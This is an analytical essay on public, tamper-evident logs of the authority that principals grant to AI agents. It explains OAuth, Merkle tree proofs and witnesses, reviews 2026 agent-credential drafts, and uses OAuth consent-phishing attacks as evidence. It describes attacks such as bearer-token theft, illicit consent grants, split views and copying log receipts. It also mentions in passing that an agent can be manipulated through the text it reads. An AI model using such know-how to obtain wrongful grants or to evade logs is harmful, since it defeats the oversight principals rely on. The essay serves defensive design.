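# Logging authority grants to AI agents instead of every agent action

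## Grants, actions and tamper-evident logs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal for a person or organisation, its *principal*, with little supervision and usually by calling on outside services. It might read a calendar, search for flights and pay for one. It needs authority for the steps that touch a private account. A *grant* is an act by which the principal, or someone acting for the principal, gives the agent authority. Each grant has a holder, a duration and a *scope*, which is the set of operations it permits and any limits on amount, resource or time.

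A grant is permission that a principal gives an agent, and an action is anything the agent does afterwards. For example, a principal might grant an agent permission to buy one flight on a particular booking site before Friday, for no more than $600. The agent's searches, the forty itineraries it opens and its $412 payment are actions. A principal makes few grants, each at a definite moment, but an agent may perform thousands of actions in a day, and a list of them can amount to a detailed record of the principal's life.

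An *action log* records each operation an agent performs. A *grant log* would be a public, append-only list of grants, their scopes and their revocations, and would not record what the agent did with them. No grant log for AI agents is known to be in general use, but the web has had a similar system, Certificate Transparency, for more than a decade. It publishes the certificates that servers use to prove they belong to a given website, but not visitors' connections to those servers. Whether the same approach would suit agents depends on how software receives authority today and on what a public log can prove.

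### How software receives authority

OAuth 2.0 is the common way to give a program limited access to an online account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice it replaced, in which users gave their passwords to third-party applications. Each application had to store the password, often in clear text, and had full access to the account with no time limit. Users could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all of them.

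OAuth gives the application a credential of its own. A *credential*, here, is the digital object an agent presents to show that it holds a grant. Hardt's standard has four roles. The "resource owner" is the principal, and the "client" is the software that wants access, in this case the agent. The "authorization server" is an *issuer*, a party that creates credentials. The "resource server" is the *service*, which receives the agent's request and decides whether to accept its credential. In the usual flow they interact like this:

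1. The agent sends the principal's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading a calendar.
2. The authorization server checks who the principal is, normally through a login, and shows a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions it seeks. The principal approves or refuses. The agent never sees the password.
3. After an approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code.
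4. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server and exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. It may also receive a refresh token.
5. The agent attaches the access token to its requests. The service checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.
6. Once the access token has expired, the service answers with an error. The agent takes the refresh token back to the authorization server and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one. The refresh token never goes to the service.

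The grant happens at step 2, and the later steps handle credentials. (Hardt calls the credential in step 3 an "authorization grant", but "grant" has a wider sense here.) A grant log would need only one entry for an agent that keeps its access for ninety days, even though the agent could use 2,160 hour-long tokens and take any number of actions under that single approval.

Some grants involve no consent screen. Hardt's standard also lets a client obtain a token with its own credentials, either to act for itself or to use access that someone arranged with the authorization server beforehand. A company administrator may well connect an agent to the firm's records this way, so a log that recorded only consent-screen approvals would miss some grants.

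South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to build delegation to agents on this machinery, adding credentials that identify the agent and its user. Their flight example shows that a scope is worth recording when something other than the agent enforces it. A user could paste a card number into the agent's prompt and ask it to stay within a budget, but that works only as long as the model behaves as expected and nobody manipulates it through the text it reads. Alternatively, the booking service could store the card and enforce a spending limit. South and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse: authentication confirms who someone is, authorization determines what they may do, and auditability lets all parties check that claims and credentials remain unaltered. Auditability in this sense applies to an agent's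 claims and credentials and doesn't require a record of its actions.

### Bearer tokens and theft

Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion to the main standard, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without showing that it also holds a cryptographic key.

If a thief copies such a token from a compromised laptop and uses it, the service receives a valid token and cannot tell from the token alone that a thief sent it. The thief is using an existing grant. The principal has approved nothing new and the authorization server has issued nothing new, so a grant log would not change unless the principal noticed the theft and revoked the grant. An attacker who instead tricks the principal into clicking "approve" on a consent screen causes a new grant, which the log would record. This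 is a *wrongful grant*, meaning one the principal did not make or made because of a deception.

A stolen refresh token differs slightly because the thief has to go back to the issuer to use it, and the issuer may require the client to identify itself. Even then, the new access token falls under the original approval. A service can also require proof of a key along with the token, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. This protection works when the token is used and does not depend on a log.

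### A Merkle tree with eight entries

For a public log to serve as evidence, readers need protection against its operator, who could otherwise delete an embarrassing entry or add a backdated one. The standard protection is a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes, and nobody can in practice find two inputs that produce the same output.

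Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7:

```
                    root
               /            \
          h0123              h4567
         /     \            /     \
      h01      h23       h45      h67
      / \      / \       / \      / \
    h0   h1  h2   h3   h4   h5  h6   h7
    |    |   |    |    |    |   |    |
    d0   d1  d2   d3   d4   d5  d6   d7
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets the hashing rules. A leaf hash is the hash of a zero byte followed by the entry, so h5 = H(0x00 || d5), where || means "joined to". Each node above the leaves is the hash of a one byte followed by its two children, so h45 = H(0x01 || h4 || h5). The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of interior hashes as an entry. Changing one letter of d5 changes h5, then h45, then h4567, and finally the root at the top of the tree, so the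 root serves as a fingerprint of the whole list in its order.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the tree without sending the other entries. For d5, the proof consists of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. A reader who has d5 computes h5, joins it with h4 to get h45, joins that with h67 to get h4567, and joins h0123 with that to get a root. If this root matches the log's published root, d5 is in the log at that position. The proof grows with the depth of the tree, so a million entries need about 20 hashes and a billion about 30. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*, a blog essay, calculates the proof size for Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues over 3 million certificates a day. A tree of one day's certificates has a depth of about 22, and a proof takes up 600 to 700 bytes.

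A **consistency proof** shows that a longer log is an earlier log plus additions. Suppose a reader saved the root, h0123, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The proof is the single hash h4567, which must give the new root when joined with h0123. If the reader had instead saved the root at six entries, the proof would need three hashes, h0123, h45 and h67. The reader joins h0123 with h45, which must give the old root, then joins h45 with h67 to get h4567, and h0123 with h4567, which must give the new root. Because both calculations use the same h0123 and h45, at least one result would be wrong if the operator had changed any of the first six entries.

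The operator periodically publishes a **signed tree head**, which contains the number of entries, the root, a timestamp and the operator's signature over all three. Careful readers keep the last one they saw and ask for a consistency proof whenever a new one appears. An operator can still rewrite its database, but these readers can detect the change because the operator cannot produce a valid proof from a tree head they already hold. "Tamper-evident" is therefore a more accurate term than "tamper-proof", which the Certificate Transparency project's website uses for its log.

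A tree of this kind provides a short proof that an entry is present, but not that one is absent. So a principal who wants to know that nobody has logged a grant in her name without her knowledge has to read every entry or rely on someone who does. Such a reader, called a *monitor*, checks the log for entries concerning a principal and raises an alarm.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

Inclusion and consistency proofs do not prevent an operator from keeping two trees. Suppose both have the same first seven entries, but the eighth is a forgery in Alice's name in one tree and something harmless in the other. The operator shows the tree with the forgery to the service that the attacker wants to deceive, and the harmless tree to Alice. Each reader receives a correctly signed tree head, valid inclusion proofs, and a valid consistency proof from size seven. This is a *split view*, and neither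 reader can detect it alone.

The operator has now signed two different roots for a log of eight entries. No consistency proof can connect the two branches, so the operator must permanently keep the two audiences from comparing tree heads. If Alice and the service ever do compare them, the two signatures will prove to any third party that the operator showed them conflicting logs. Engineers call this exchange among readers gossip. Laurie and colleagues leave it undefined, as a matter still under research, and accept that clients therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

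Witnesses do the same job in a more organised way. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it saw, asks for a consistency proof to the new one, and countersigns only if the proof holds. Readers reject any tree head without enough countersignatures. If they require *k* countersignatures from a fixed set of *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both of any two conflicting tree heads, and all of those witnesses must be dishonest. One corrupt witness can therefore be enough to permit a split when the threshold is three out of five, while the operator needs three when it is four out of five.

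The same kind of log could record grants instead of certificates. Laurie and colleagues remark that the mechanism would work for any binary data, given some criterion for what a log accepts. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a design guide for its Trillian software, aims to generalise the technique to arbitrary data.

### Certificate Transparency

In 2011 attackers compromised DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained a series of bogus certificates, including one for Google. A certificate authority attests that a public key belongs to a domain name, and browsers rely on that attestation, so anyone with a false certificate for a site can impersonate it to visitors. Educated Guesswork points out that the system was especially fragile because browsers trusted many authorities and nearly all of them could vouch for any domain, which made each one a single point of failure for the entire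 web. Domain owners also had no way to find out that an authority had issued a false certificate for their domain.

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all then at Google, designed Certificate Transparency in response. Certificate authorities would publish every certificate they issued, and domain owners would look for ones they had not requested.

To issue a certificate, the authority first checks that the applicant controls the domain. The finished certificate must contain evidence that it is in a log, but the log can only accept something that already exists. The authority therefore makes a *precertificate*, which has all the content of the final certificate plus an extension (the "poison extension") that causes browsers to reject it. Version 2.0 of the specification replaces the extension with a different file format that serves the same purpose. The authority sends the precertificate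 to several logs. Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, signing the precertificate counts as a binding intent to issue, so an authority cannot excuse a bad precertificate by saying that it never completed the final certificate.

Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which the authority embeds in the certificate. The timestamp is a *receipt*, a log's signed statement that an entry is in the log or will be by a stated time. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) calls it an inclusion promise, which anybody can check with the log's public key. The log has a fixed period, usually 24 hours, to add the entry, so that a slow log does not delay issuance. Until the entry is added, the certificate can be in use without being visible in the log. A log may also serve a tree head that is itself one such period old. Laurie and colleagues therefore calculate that a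 false certificate can be in use without being open to audit for at most twice the period, or 48 hours in practice.

Publication alone would catch only honest mistakes, because a dishonest authority could give an attacker a false certificate without logging it. Browsers therefore have to refuse certificates that arrive without timestamped receipts from logs. Chrome made logging mandatory for all newly issued certificates in April 2018, and Chrome and Safari now require two or more receipts, depending on the certificate's lifetime. Requiring receipts from different logs makes it harder for an authority and a single log to collude.

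Monitors fetch each new entry from the logs they watch, check that the entries reproduce the signed root, and alert subscribers when a certificate for one of their domains appears. This last step is the weakest. According to Educated Guesswork, false certificates for large, well-run sites will probably be discovered, but those for small sites could easily go unnoticed. Large operators can miss them too. False certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a well-known public DNS service, were in the logs for months before anyone objected.

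Detection can have serious consequences for an authority. Symantec, then a major authority, issued test certificates for 76 domains it did not own, some of them Google's, and for another 2,458 domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by demanding that Symantec log its certificates, and between 2016 and 2018 browsers gradually stopped trusting the company after a series of operational failures. Much of the log's value comes from this threat, since a single suspicious entry gives investigators a reason to review everything else the same authority has issued.

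The logs do not record connections. When someone visits a site, the server sends its certificate with the receipts inside, and the browser checks the signatures without contacting the log. A browser could ask the log for an inclusion proof, which would be stronger evidence than the receipt's promise, but Laurie and colleagues warn that the request would disclose to the log which server the user had been talking to. They prefer that the server supply the proof. The log entries do, however, expose host names that an outsider might not otherwise discover. If a service queried a grant log on every agent request, the queries would similarly turn a record of grants into a partial record of actions.

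Certificate Transparency also does not prevent bad issuance. A log accepts any submission whose chain of signatures ends at an authority on its list. This rule keeps out junk and ensures that every entry has an identifiable issuer, but the log does not check whether the applicant owned the domain. Logs do not revoke certificates either. An owner who finds a false certificate has to ask the authority to revoke it, and the authority might refuse. The certificate's entry stays in the log unchanged either way. A grant log of the kind described above would go further than Certificate Transparency by publishing withdrawals as well as grants.

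### Static logs and Merkle Tree Certificates

Two engineering changes have altered what "copying Certificate Transparency" means in 2026. The first is in how a log delivers its data. Under the original interface, a log server computes a proof each time a client asks for one. A static, tile-based log instead splits the tree into files called tiles, each containing a block of neighbouring hashes. A full tile never changes, so ordinary file hosting and caches can serve it, and readers build their own proofs from the tiles they download. The Static CT API applies this design to certificates. The hashes and proofs work as in the eight-entry example, but the log is simpler to run.

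*Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* (Benjamin, 2025) describes a design that merges logging with certificate issuance, building on the work behind the Static CT API. Each certificate authority keeps a log of only the certificates it has issued. It adds entries in batches without signing them individually, then signs a new tree head (a "checkpoint"), and that one signature certifies everything in the tree. Outside cosigners, which include witnesses and mirrors that keep full copies, countersign to show that everyone is seeing the same tree. The website then presents a certificate consisting of the site's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures. Monitors must currently download every log because they cannot assume that two logs hold the same certificates. With provably consistent mirrors of one tree, they can avoid this duplicate work.

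Much of the motive is to keep certificates small. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are far larger than present ones, and a certificate with several of them would slow down every connection. Benjamin proposes marking a checkpoint as a "landmark" every hour or so and sending the landmarks to browsers in advance. A site whose entry is old enough can then present a certificate with no signatures, only a proof that leads to a landmark the browser already has. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, treats this as optional. It works only for clients that are up to date and certificates that are not brand new.

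The design is still a draft. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) published the last version of *Merkle Tree Certificates* under their own names in January 2026, before an IETF working group took it over. The IETF's document list for the group, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, shows draft 08, dated 1 November 2026, as still a working-group document.

Merkle Tree Certificates offer a second pattern for a grant log. In Certificate Transparency, an unlogged certificate can exist, and the scheme depends on browsers rejecting it. In a Merkle Tree Certificate, the proof of publication is part of the credential, so the holder has nothing to present until the entry is in the tree. This removes the gap between promise and publication, but the holder has to wait for a checkpoint and its cosignatures, and for the next landmark if it wants the compact form. A website can plan its renewals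 around an hour's delay, but an agent just told to book the last seat on tonight's flight can't plan around it.

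## How a public log of agent grants would work

Suppose the owner of a small ceramics firm approves an AI purchasing agent to read mail from the firm's suppliers and pay their invoices, up to €500 each, for 90 days. The agent makes 400 tool calls a day, which are requests to outside software, such as opening a message or sending a payment. It also starts 20 sub-agents a day, each of which might compare one invoice with one delivery note and then shut down. Over the 90 days, the owner's one approval covers 36,000 tool calls and 1,800 sub-agents.

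That approval would be one entry in a grant log. If the owner withdrew the grant early, the withdrawal would be a second entry. Whether the sub-agents also need entries depends on how the agent passes on its authority.

Under OAuth today, the firm would probably make two grants, one at its mail provider and one at its bank, because each runs its own authorization server. This example assumes that both accept credentials from a single issuer, so that it needs only one entry.

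### The log entry

Nobody has standardised a log entry for a grant. The sample certificate in Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, a proposal for agent certificates, comes fairly close. It allows a payments bot to create charges of up to £1,000 each and £5,000 a day, at no more than 60 requests an hour, and it gives the email address of the person behind the bot. An entry for the purchasing agent could look like this:

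| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry type | Grant | Separates grants from revocations |
| Grant number | A long random number | Lets a later revocation refer to this grant |
| Principal | kiln.example | The name a monitor searches for |
| Approved by | Account 5518 at the issuer | Identifies the person who clicked "approve" |
| Holder | purchasing-01, with a hash of its public key | Ties the grant to one agent |
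| Issuer | id.example | Identifies who created the credential |
| Services | mail.example, bank.example | Limits where the grant is valid |
| Scope: mail | Read messages in the "Suppliers" folder | Limits what the agent can read |
| Scope: payments | Pay invoices, at most €500 each | Limits what the agent can spend |
| Validity | 1 October 2026, 09:00 UTC, to 30 December 2026, 09:00 UTC | Sets the 90 days |
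| Sub-delegation | One level, never wider than this scope | Limits what sub-agents can receive |
| Signature | The issuer's, over all the fields above | Makes the issuer answerable for the entry |

The owner thinks of the first permission as "supplier mail", but a mail server can't identify suppliers, so the scope has to name a folder. The payment limit is easier to enforce because the bank only has to compare two numbers. The entry also shows that the grant limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments or their total, so forty €500 payments in one afternoon would be within scope.

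### From approval to revocation

The entry would pass through these steps:

1. The owner logs in at the issuer and approves the agent's request. The issuer fills in the entry, signs it and submits it to two logs with different operators.
2. Each log checks that it recognises the issuer and that the signature is valid, then returns a receipt. It does not ask the firm whether the grant is genuine.
3. The issuer combines the entry and the two receipts into a credential and sends it to the agent.
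4. On 6 October the agent wants to pay a €340 invoice for glaze. It sends the bank a payment order with the credential, and signs the order with its own key.
5. The bank checks the issuer's signature, both receipts, the dates, the agent's key and the amount. It also checks that nobody has revoked the grant, and then it pays. The payment appears in the bank's records but not in the logs.
6. A monitor downloads the logs' new entries, finds one for kiln.example and emails the firm. The owner recognises the agent and does nothing. If the entry had named an unknown agent with a €5,000 limit, this email might have been the firm's first chance to object.
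7. On 12 November the firm changes its software and the owner withdraws the grant. The issuer submits a revocation entry with the grant number, the time, the owner's account number and a new signature.

Certificate Transparency logs usually have up to 24 hours to add an entry. If the grant logs keep that limit, the agent could pay invoices for a day before any monitor can find the grant, unless the agent first waits for an inclusion proof.

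Revocation is harder than the list suggests. After 12 November the agent still has its credential, and the receipts in it are still valid because the original entry is still in the tree. An inclusion proof doesn't show whether the grant was later revoked, so the bank has to check separately. It could ask the issuer about every credential it receives, but the issuer would then learn when the agent was making payments. Alternatively, it could regularly download all new revocations and search its own copy. This is more private, but the bank might pay an invoice after a revocation and before the next download. Even then, the public entry would be useful as evidence, because if the bank paid the agent's invoice on 14 November, it could hardly claim that the firm never withdrew the grant.

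### The argument for logging grants

The case for publishing these two entries and leaving out the 36,000 tool calls depends on six premises:

1. Much of the serious misuse of agents needs a wrongful grant.
2. Services refuse agents whose grants are not in a log.
3. Somebody notices the bad entries in time to act on them.
4. The log records the real chain of authority, including what an agent passes on to its sub-agents.
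5. Logging adds something that short credential lifetimes do not already provide.
6. Log entries expose less about the principal than a record of actions would.

If all six premises are true, a grant log would reveal much of the misuse that matters and publish relatively little about the people who use agents. The log can be useful even if some premises are only partly true. For example, if only a third of serious misuse needs a wrongful grant, the log still helps with that third. The refusal premise matters more, because an attacker can stay out of the log if services accept unlogged grants. The rest of this section tests that premise, and the following sections test the other five.

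### Who could issue a wrongful grant

How much a refusal rule achieves depends on who could otherwise create a grant in secret. There are three basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who could create a wrongful grant for the firm | What a public log would add |
|---|---|---|
| One company is both issuer and service | That company, or someone who deceives the firm's staff into approving | A record that the company cannot quietly change |
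| Many issuers can issue for the firm | Any issuer the service accepts, including ones the firm has never dealt with | Possibly the firm's only way to find out |
| The firm signs its own grants | Anyone who steals or misuses the firm's key | A warning that someone has used the key |

In OAuth, one company is often both issuer and service. A mail provider, for example, runs the authorization server and also stores the mail. No outside issuer can create a token for its mailboxes, so the problem that Certificate Transparency was built to solve mostly doesn't arise. A dishonest provider, or an attacker who controls its systems, can read the mail directly without a grant. The refusal rule is also weak here because the provider would be refusing credentials that it issued itself.

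An attacker could still trick the firm's owner into approving a malicious agent. The log would contain that grant, but the provider already knows about it and could notify the owner by email or on a settings page without a public log. A log would stop the provider from later denying or backdating the grant. It would also let outside researchers look for the same malicious agent across thousands of customers. I think these benefits are real but smaller than what the web gained from logging certificates.

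Suppose instead that the bank accepts credentials from forty issuers. Any of them could create a credential in which kiln.example appears to let some agent pay invoices. The firm has an account with one issuer and no practical way to ask the other thirty-nine what they have issued in its name. Website owners were in the same position when DigiNotar's attackers obtained a certificate for Google. A log is most revealing in this situation. *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) would give agents many issuers too. The extension is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for agent traffic. Hood invites DigiCert, Let's Encrypt and other web certificate authorities to issue agent certificates, along with any new companies that want to.

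If the firm signs its own grants and services accept no other signature, an outside issuer's mistake can't harm the firm. A thief who copies the firm's key can still sign grants, but the firm could find them in a log and see that nobody there made them. Somebody must still vouch to the bank that the key belongs to the firm. A ceramics firm would also probably pay a provider to look after its key, and that provider could then sign in the firm's name.

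APKI falls between the last two arrangements. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority under a shared root, and Sharif requires each authority to check that it may issue certificates for an agent's domain. Services accept only domains they have configured in advance. Another company's authority therefore should not be able to issue a working certificate for kiln.example, so the log is mainly useful against theft of the firm's own issuing key or abuse by an insider.

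### The enforcement problem

On the web, a few browser makers could impose logging on everyone else. When Chrome made it mandatory in 2018, certificate authorities had to comply or sell certificates that didn't work in Chrome. Browsers were also well placed to enforce logging because they check every site a visitor opens and act for the visitor, whom a false certificate would deceive.

With agents, the service does the checking. Thousands of banks, mail providers and shops would each have to decide to refuse unlogged grants, and most of the agents they turned away would belong to legitimate customers. A bank has some reason to refuse them anyway, because it may have to refund a fraudulent payment. A mail provider has less reason, and a service that starts refusing before its competitors do may lose customers to them. Hood compares AGTP to web certificates, with the trust stores of "AGTP-aware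 infrastructure" taking the place of those in browsers and operating systems, but that term means whoever chooses to adopt the protocol.

The few large AI companies can't enforce logging as browser makers do, because their software presents the credential rather than checking it. Even if all of them refused to run agents without logged grants, an attacker could use other software to present a credential whose grant wasn't logged, and the bank would still have to reject it.

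Services would also have to block agents from connecting by other means. As Sharif notes, agents now authenticate with OAuth bearer tokens and API keys (long-lived secret strings that identify a program). A bank that requires receipts with agent certificates but still accepts API keys leaves attackers an easy alternative. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and its owner's password is even harder to block, because the bank may not be able to tell that it is an agent.

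It is more plausible that services would refuse agents without a logged grant where one body already sets rules for many services. A card network, for example, could require a logged grant for every payment an agent starts. That might cover the firm's €500 invoices but not the supplier mail, and email has no comparable body. Services do not generally refuse such agents today, and this would probably have to change one industry at a time.

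### The drafts of 2026

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose logs for agent credentials. *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* (Burls, 2026) adapts the batch design of Merkle Tree Certificates to agents. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a log for AGTP. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) includes a log in a wider identity system.

These are proposals by individuals, not adopted standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it. The IETF's page for the April version of Sharif's draft, for example, lists it as an individual document with no publication stream.

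| Design | Contents of an entry | Way for outsiders to list entries | Duty to refuse unlogged credentials | Log operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APKI (Sharif) | Hash of a certificate | Not spelled out | Yes | Independent of the issuers |
| MTAC (Burls) | Six fields, including self-declared scopes | None | Built into the credential | The issuer, with a witness |
| AGTP certificate log (Hood) | Certificate details without the scope | Not spelled out | No | Not specified |
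| AGTP Transparency Log (Hood) | An agent's founding document, or a change in its status | None | Only for agents that rely on the log | The issuing platform |
| OpenA2A AIP (Fane) | Not specified | Not specified | No | The issuing registry |

Burls also describes related systems, including a log of agent registrations that GoDaddy runs in production for its Agent Name Service. Anyone can query the log. A registration shows that an agent exists, but a grant log would have to show who gave the agent authority and for what.

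### Receipts and refusal in the drafts

Sharif comes closest to turning the refusal premise into a technical rule. The certificate authority submits each certificate to at least one log before issuing it, and the log returns a receipt, called a Signed Agent Timestamp in APKI. The authority embeds the timestamp in the certificate. Services must reject certificates that lack a valid one, and for sensitive operations they should require timestamps from two independent logs.

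The order of these steps has a flaw. The timestamp contains a hash of the certificate that the authority submitted. Embedding the timestamp changes the certificate, so the authority has to sign it again, and the finished certificate has a different hash. The bank can't reconstruct the submitted version because it doesn't have the authority's signature on that version. Certificate Transparency solved this with the precertificate, but Sharif defines no equivalent. Under Sharif's rules, the bank can confirm that a log signed some hash, but not that the hash belongs to the certificate it is checking. Someone with a stolen issuing key could copy a timestamp from a logged certificate into an unlogged one.

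The AGTP Transparency Log has a similar loop. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document, the "Agent Genesis", and the log accepts the document only if its hash matches the identifier in the entry. But Hood also has the platform insert the log's receipt into the document before computing the identifier, so the platform would need the identifier to obtain the receipt and the receipt to compute the identifier. An equivalent of the precertificate would probably fix both designs.

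MTAC avoids the loop by placing the proof alongside the entry instead of inside it, as a Merkle Tree Certificate does. A service that checks credentials correctly will reject any that aren't logged. Burls reports that in a test on 21 July 2026, the published verifier accepted a genuine credential and rejected a corrupted signature, a substituted issuer key and an entry with one altered byte.

For the AGTP certificate log, by contrast, Hood allows issuers to omit the receipt until a log is operating. Hood also forbids services, for now, from basing trust decisions on whether a receipt is present, so a service that refused unlogged certificates would violate the specification. In AGTP's separate Transparency Log, services must check the inclusion proof for an agent whose identity depends on the log. But agents can also reach AGTP's highest trust tier in two other equivalent ways, one of which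 relies on the domain name system.

Refusing unlogged certificates also achieves little if the service then ignores the scope. APKI certificates use X.509, the web's certificate format, in which each extension is marked critical or non-critical. Software that doesn't understand a critical extension must reject the certificate, but it may ignore a non-critical one. Sharif recommends marking the capabilities extension, which holds the scope and spending limits, as non-critical, but elsewhere in the same draft tells services to deny access if the extension is missing or unreadable. A bank that has implemented APKI would follow the second rule and enforce the €500 limit. A bank with ordinary certificate software could accept the agent's certificate as proof of identity without checking the limit. Hood marks AGTP's scope list as critical, which is safer, although older software would then reject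 the certificates.

### What a monitor could read

A monitor working for the ceramics firm has to find every entry that names kiln.example and read the scope of each one. None of the drafts clearly makes both possible.

In APKI, each leaf of the tree is the hash of a certificate. Sharif advises organisations to watch the log for unauthorised certificates in their own domain, bulk registrations and suspiciously high trust scores (ratings from 0 to 100 in each certificate). A monitor can't recover any of this from a 32-byte hash. With hashes alone, the firm could confirm that a certificate it already has is in the log, but it couldn't discover one that an attacker had obtained. The draft's privacy advice treats capabilities in the log as visible to everyone, so Sharif probably expects logs to store and supply the full certificates, as Certificate Transparency logs do. If so, the draft needs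 to require this and define how monitors fetch the certificates.

APKI also logs certificates rather than grants. Its certificates last an hour by default and agents should renew them halfway through, so a purchasing agent running continuously would produce 48 entries a day, or 4,320 over the 90 days. A monitor would have to work out that all 4,320 entries came from one approval.

Anyone who has an MTAC entry can read it. Each entry has six fields: a version number, the agent, its sponsor, its scopes, and the start and end of its validity. The purchasing agent's entry would name the firm as sponsor and might list "read supplier mail" and "pay invoices up to €500" as scopes. But the party requesting the credential declares these scopes, the issuer only records them, and Burls defines no vocabulary for them. An entry is therefore not evidence that the firm authorised anything, even though the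 field is called `authorized_scopes`. Burls also warns services not to treat a declared scope as proof of what an agent did.

The more basic obstacle is that MTAC specifies no way to list entries. The issuer has them all, and each agent has its own, but the firm can't look up the entries that name it as sponsor. An attacker's entry could sit in a correctly signed tree for months without the firm being able to find it. Publishing the roots doesn't help much, because nobody can read the entries behind them. Burls's implementation posts the roots to an Ethereum test network, where anyone can only compare a root with the one they hold. A witness countersigns each batch and can expose missing batches, but Burls states that this does not prevent split views. Preventing them would require an independent witness and a way to list the entries, and the draft leaves both to future work. It also specifies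 no revocation. Services can check MTAC credentials offline, but in its present form MTAC can't be monitored in the way a grant log requires.

An entry in the AGTP certificate log contains the certificate's serial number, the agent, its owner and several other details, but omits the scope of the agent's authority, which the certificate itself contains. A monitor could warn the firm about an agent it didn't know about, but couldn't warn it that a new certificate gave its own purchasing agent much wider authority. Hood also allows the log to replace the owner's name with a pseudonym that regulators and auditors can resolve. The firm would then need to know its pseudonym to search for its own entries.

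The same entry has a "revocation status" field that changes when the issuer revokes the certificate, which doesn't fit an append-only tree. If the leaf hash covers the field, changing it breaks the tree, and if the hash doesn't cover it, the operator can change it without detection. The AGTP Transparency Log avoids this problem by adding a new entry for each revocation, suspension or reinstatement. Its entries for new agents contain the whole founding document, which includes the agent's scope. But its interface offers only receipts, proofs and tree heads, so a monitor could verify that the log was growing consistently but couldn't read its entries. Hood wrote in May that this log supersedes the certificate log, but the June version of the certificate extension still defines its own log.

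Fane's draft describes the OpenA2A log in one paragraph. A registry records identity and credential events in a Merkle tree, and any party can obtain an inclusion proof. The draft doesn't define a format for log entries, and the discovery document in which a provider lists its endpoints has no endpoint for the log. Capabilities are short strings such as `payment:process`, which cannot express a €500 limit. A separate audit log on the provider's server does include grants and withdrawals of capabilities among its standard events, alongside records of what agents did.

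In both OpenA2A and the AGTP Transparency Log, the party that issues credentials also runs the log. Hood presents this as a strength, because an agent without the platform's signing key can't forge or delete its own record. That helps against a dishonest agent, but Certificate Transparency was created in response to failures by issuers. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could log a fraudulent agent, backdate entries or show different logs to different readers. He leaves the rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version. Sharif's draft requires log operators to be independent of the certificate authorities, but its sample certificate lists "CyberSecAI Org CA" as the issuer and "CyberSecAI-ATL-01" as the log.

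## Wrongful grants: the evidence from OAuth consent attacks

A grant log is only worth building if attackers often need a grant that shouldn't exist. The record of AI agent misuse isn't yet long enough to show whether they do. Attackers have tricked people into approving malicious OAuth applications since at least 2017, and these attacks are the closest available evidence because many agents get access to email and files through the same consent screens.

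Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*, a guide for administrators, describes the basic attack. The attacker registers an application with a provider such as Microsoft and persuades a user to open its consent screen. The login page and the consent screen are both genuine. If the user accepts, the application can access the mail, contacts or files listed on the screen. Microsoft calls this wrongful grant, obtained by deception, an *illicit consent grant*. For example, the owner of the ceramics firm might approve an application called "Supplier Catalogue" and give a stranger access to her mailbox without revealing her password.

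### Why a new password doesn't help

People who suspect a break-in usually change their password, but this doesn't remove an illicit grant because the application has its own tokens. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a code or a device as well as a password, doesn't prevent the attack because the victim completes it on the real login page before approving the application. The application can then use a refresh token to keep its access without another login. An issuer could cancel all of a user's tokens after a password change, but the user would then have to reconnect every legitimate application.

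An attacker keeps access after a password change, until the victim removes the malicious application in their account's security settings. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public notice of 1 September, warns that victims may think changing the password has solved the problem. Microsoft recommends that organisations disable a malicious application instead of deleting it, because a deleted one can return when another employee approves it.

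SC Media's *OAuth token abuse* explains that an ordinary employee who approves a malicious app can expose only what that employee can open, while access to every mailbox in a company requires an administrator's approval. Most attackers still target ordinary users. Microsoft's incident responders report that 99% of consent phishing attacks use some combination of six groups of permissions: mail, contacts, mailbox settings, people, files and notes. A legitimate AI assistant that answers email and drafts documents would request many of the same permissions, so a monitor often couldn't tell an attack from a useful agent by the permissions requested.

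### What providers already record

Large providers already keep private grant logs for their business customers. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, adds a "Consent to application" event to an organisation's audit log when someone there approves an outside application. The event shows whether an administrator approved it for everyone in the organisation. It doesn't show an attacker registering the application, because that happens in the attacker's own Microsoft environment, according to SC Media.

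Microsoft tells investigators to look for applications with misspelled, bland or "hacker-sounding" names, and for permissions to read or write everything. They should also check for applications that use recently registered domains and for unexpected approvals by senior staff. Organisations with many applications and users should review their grants weekly.

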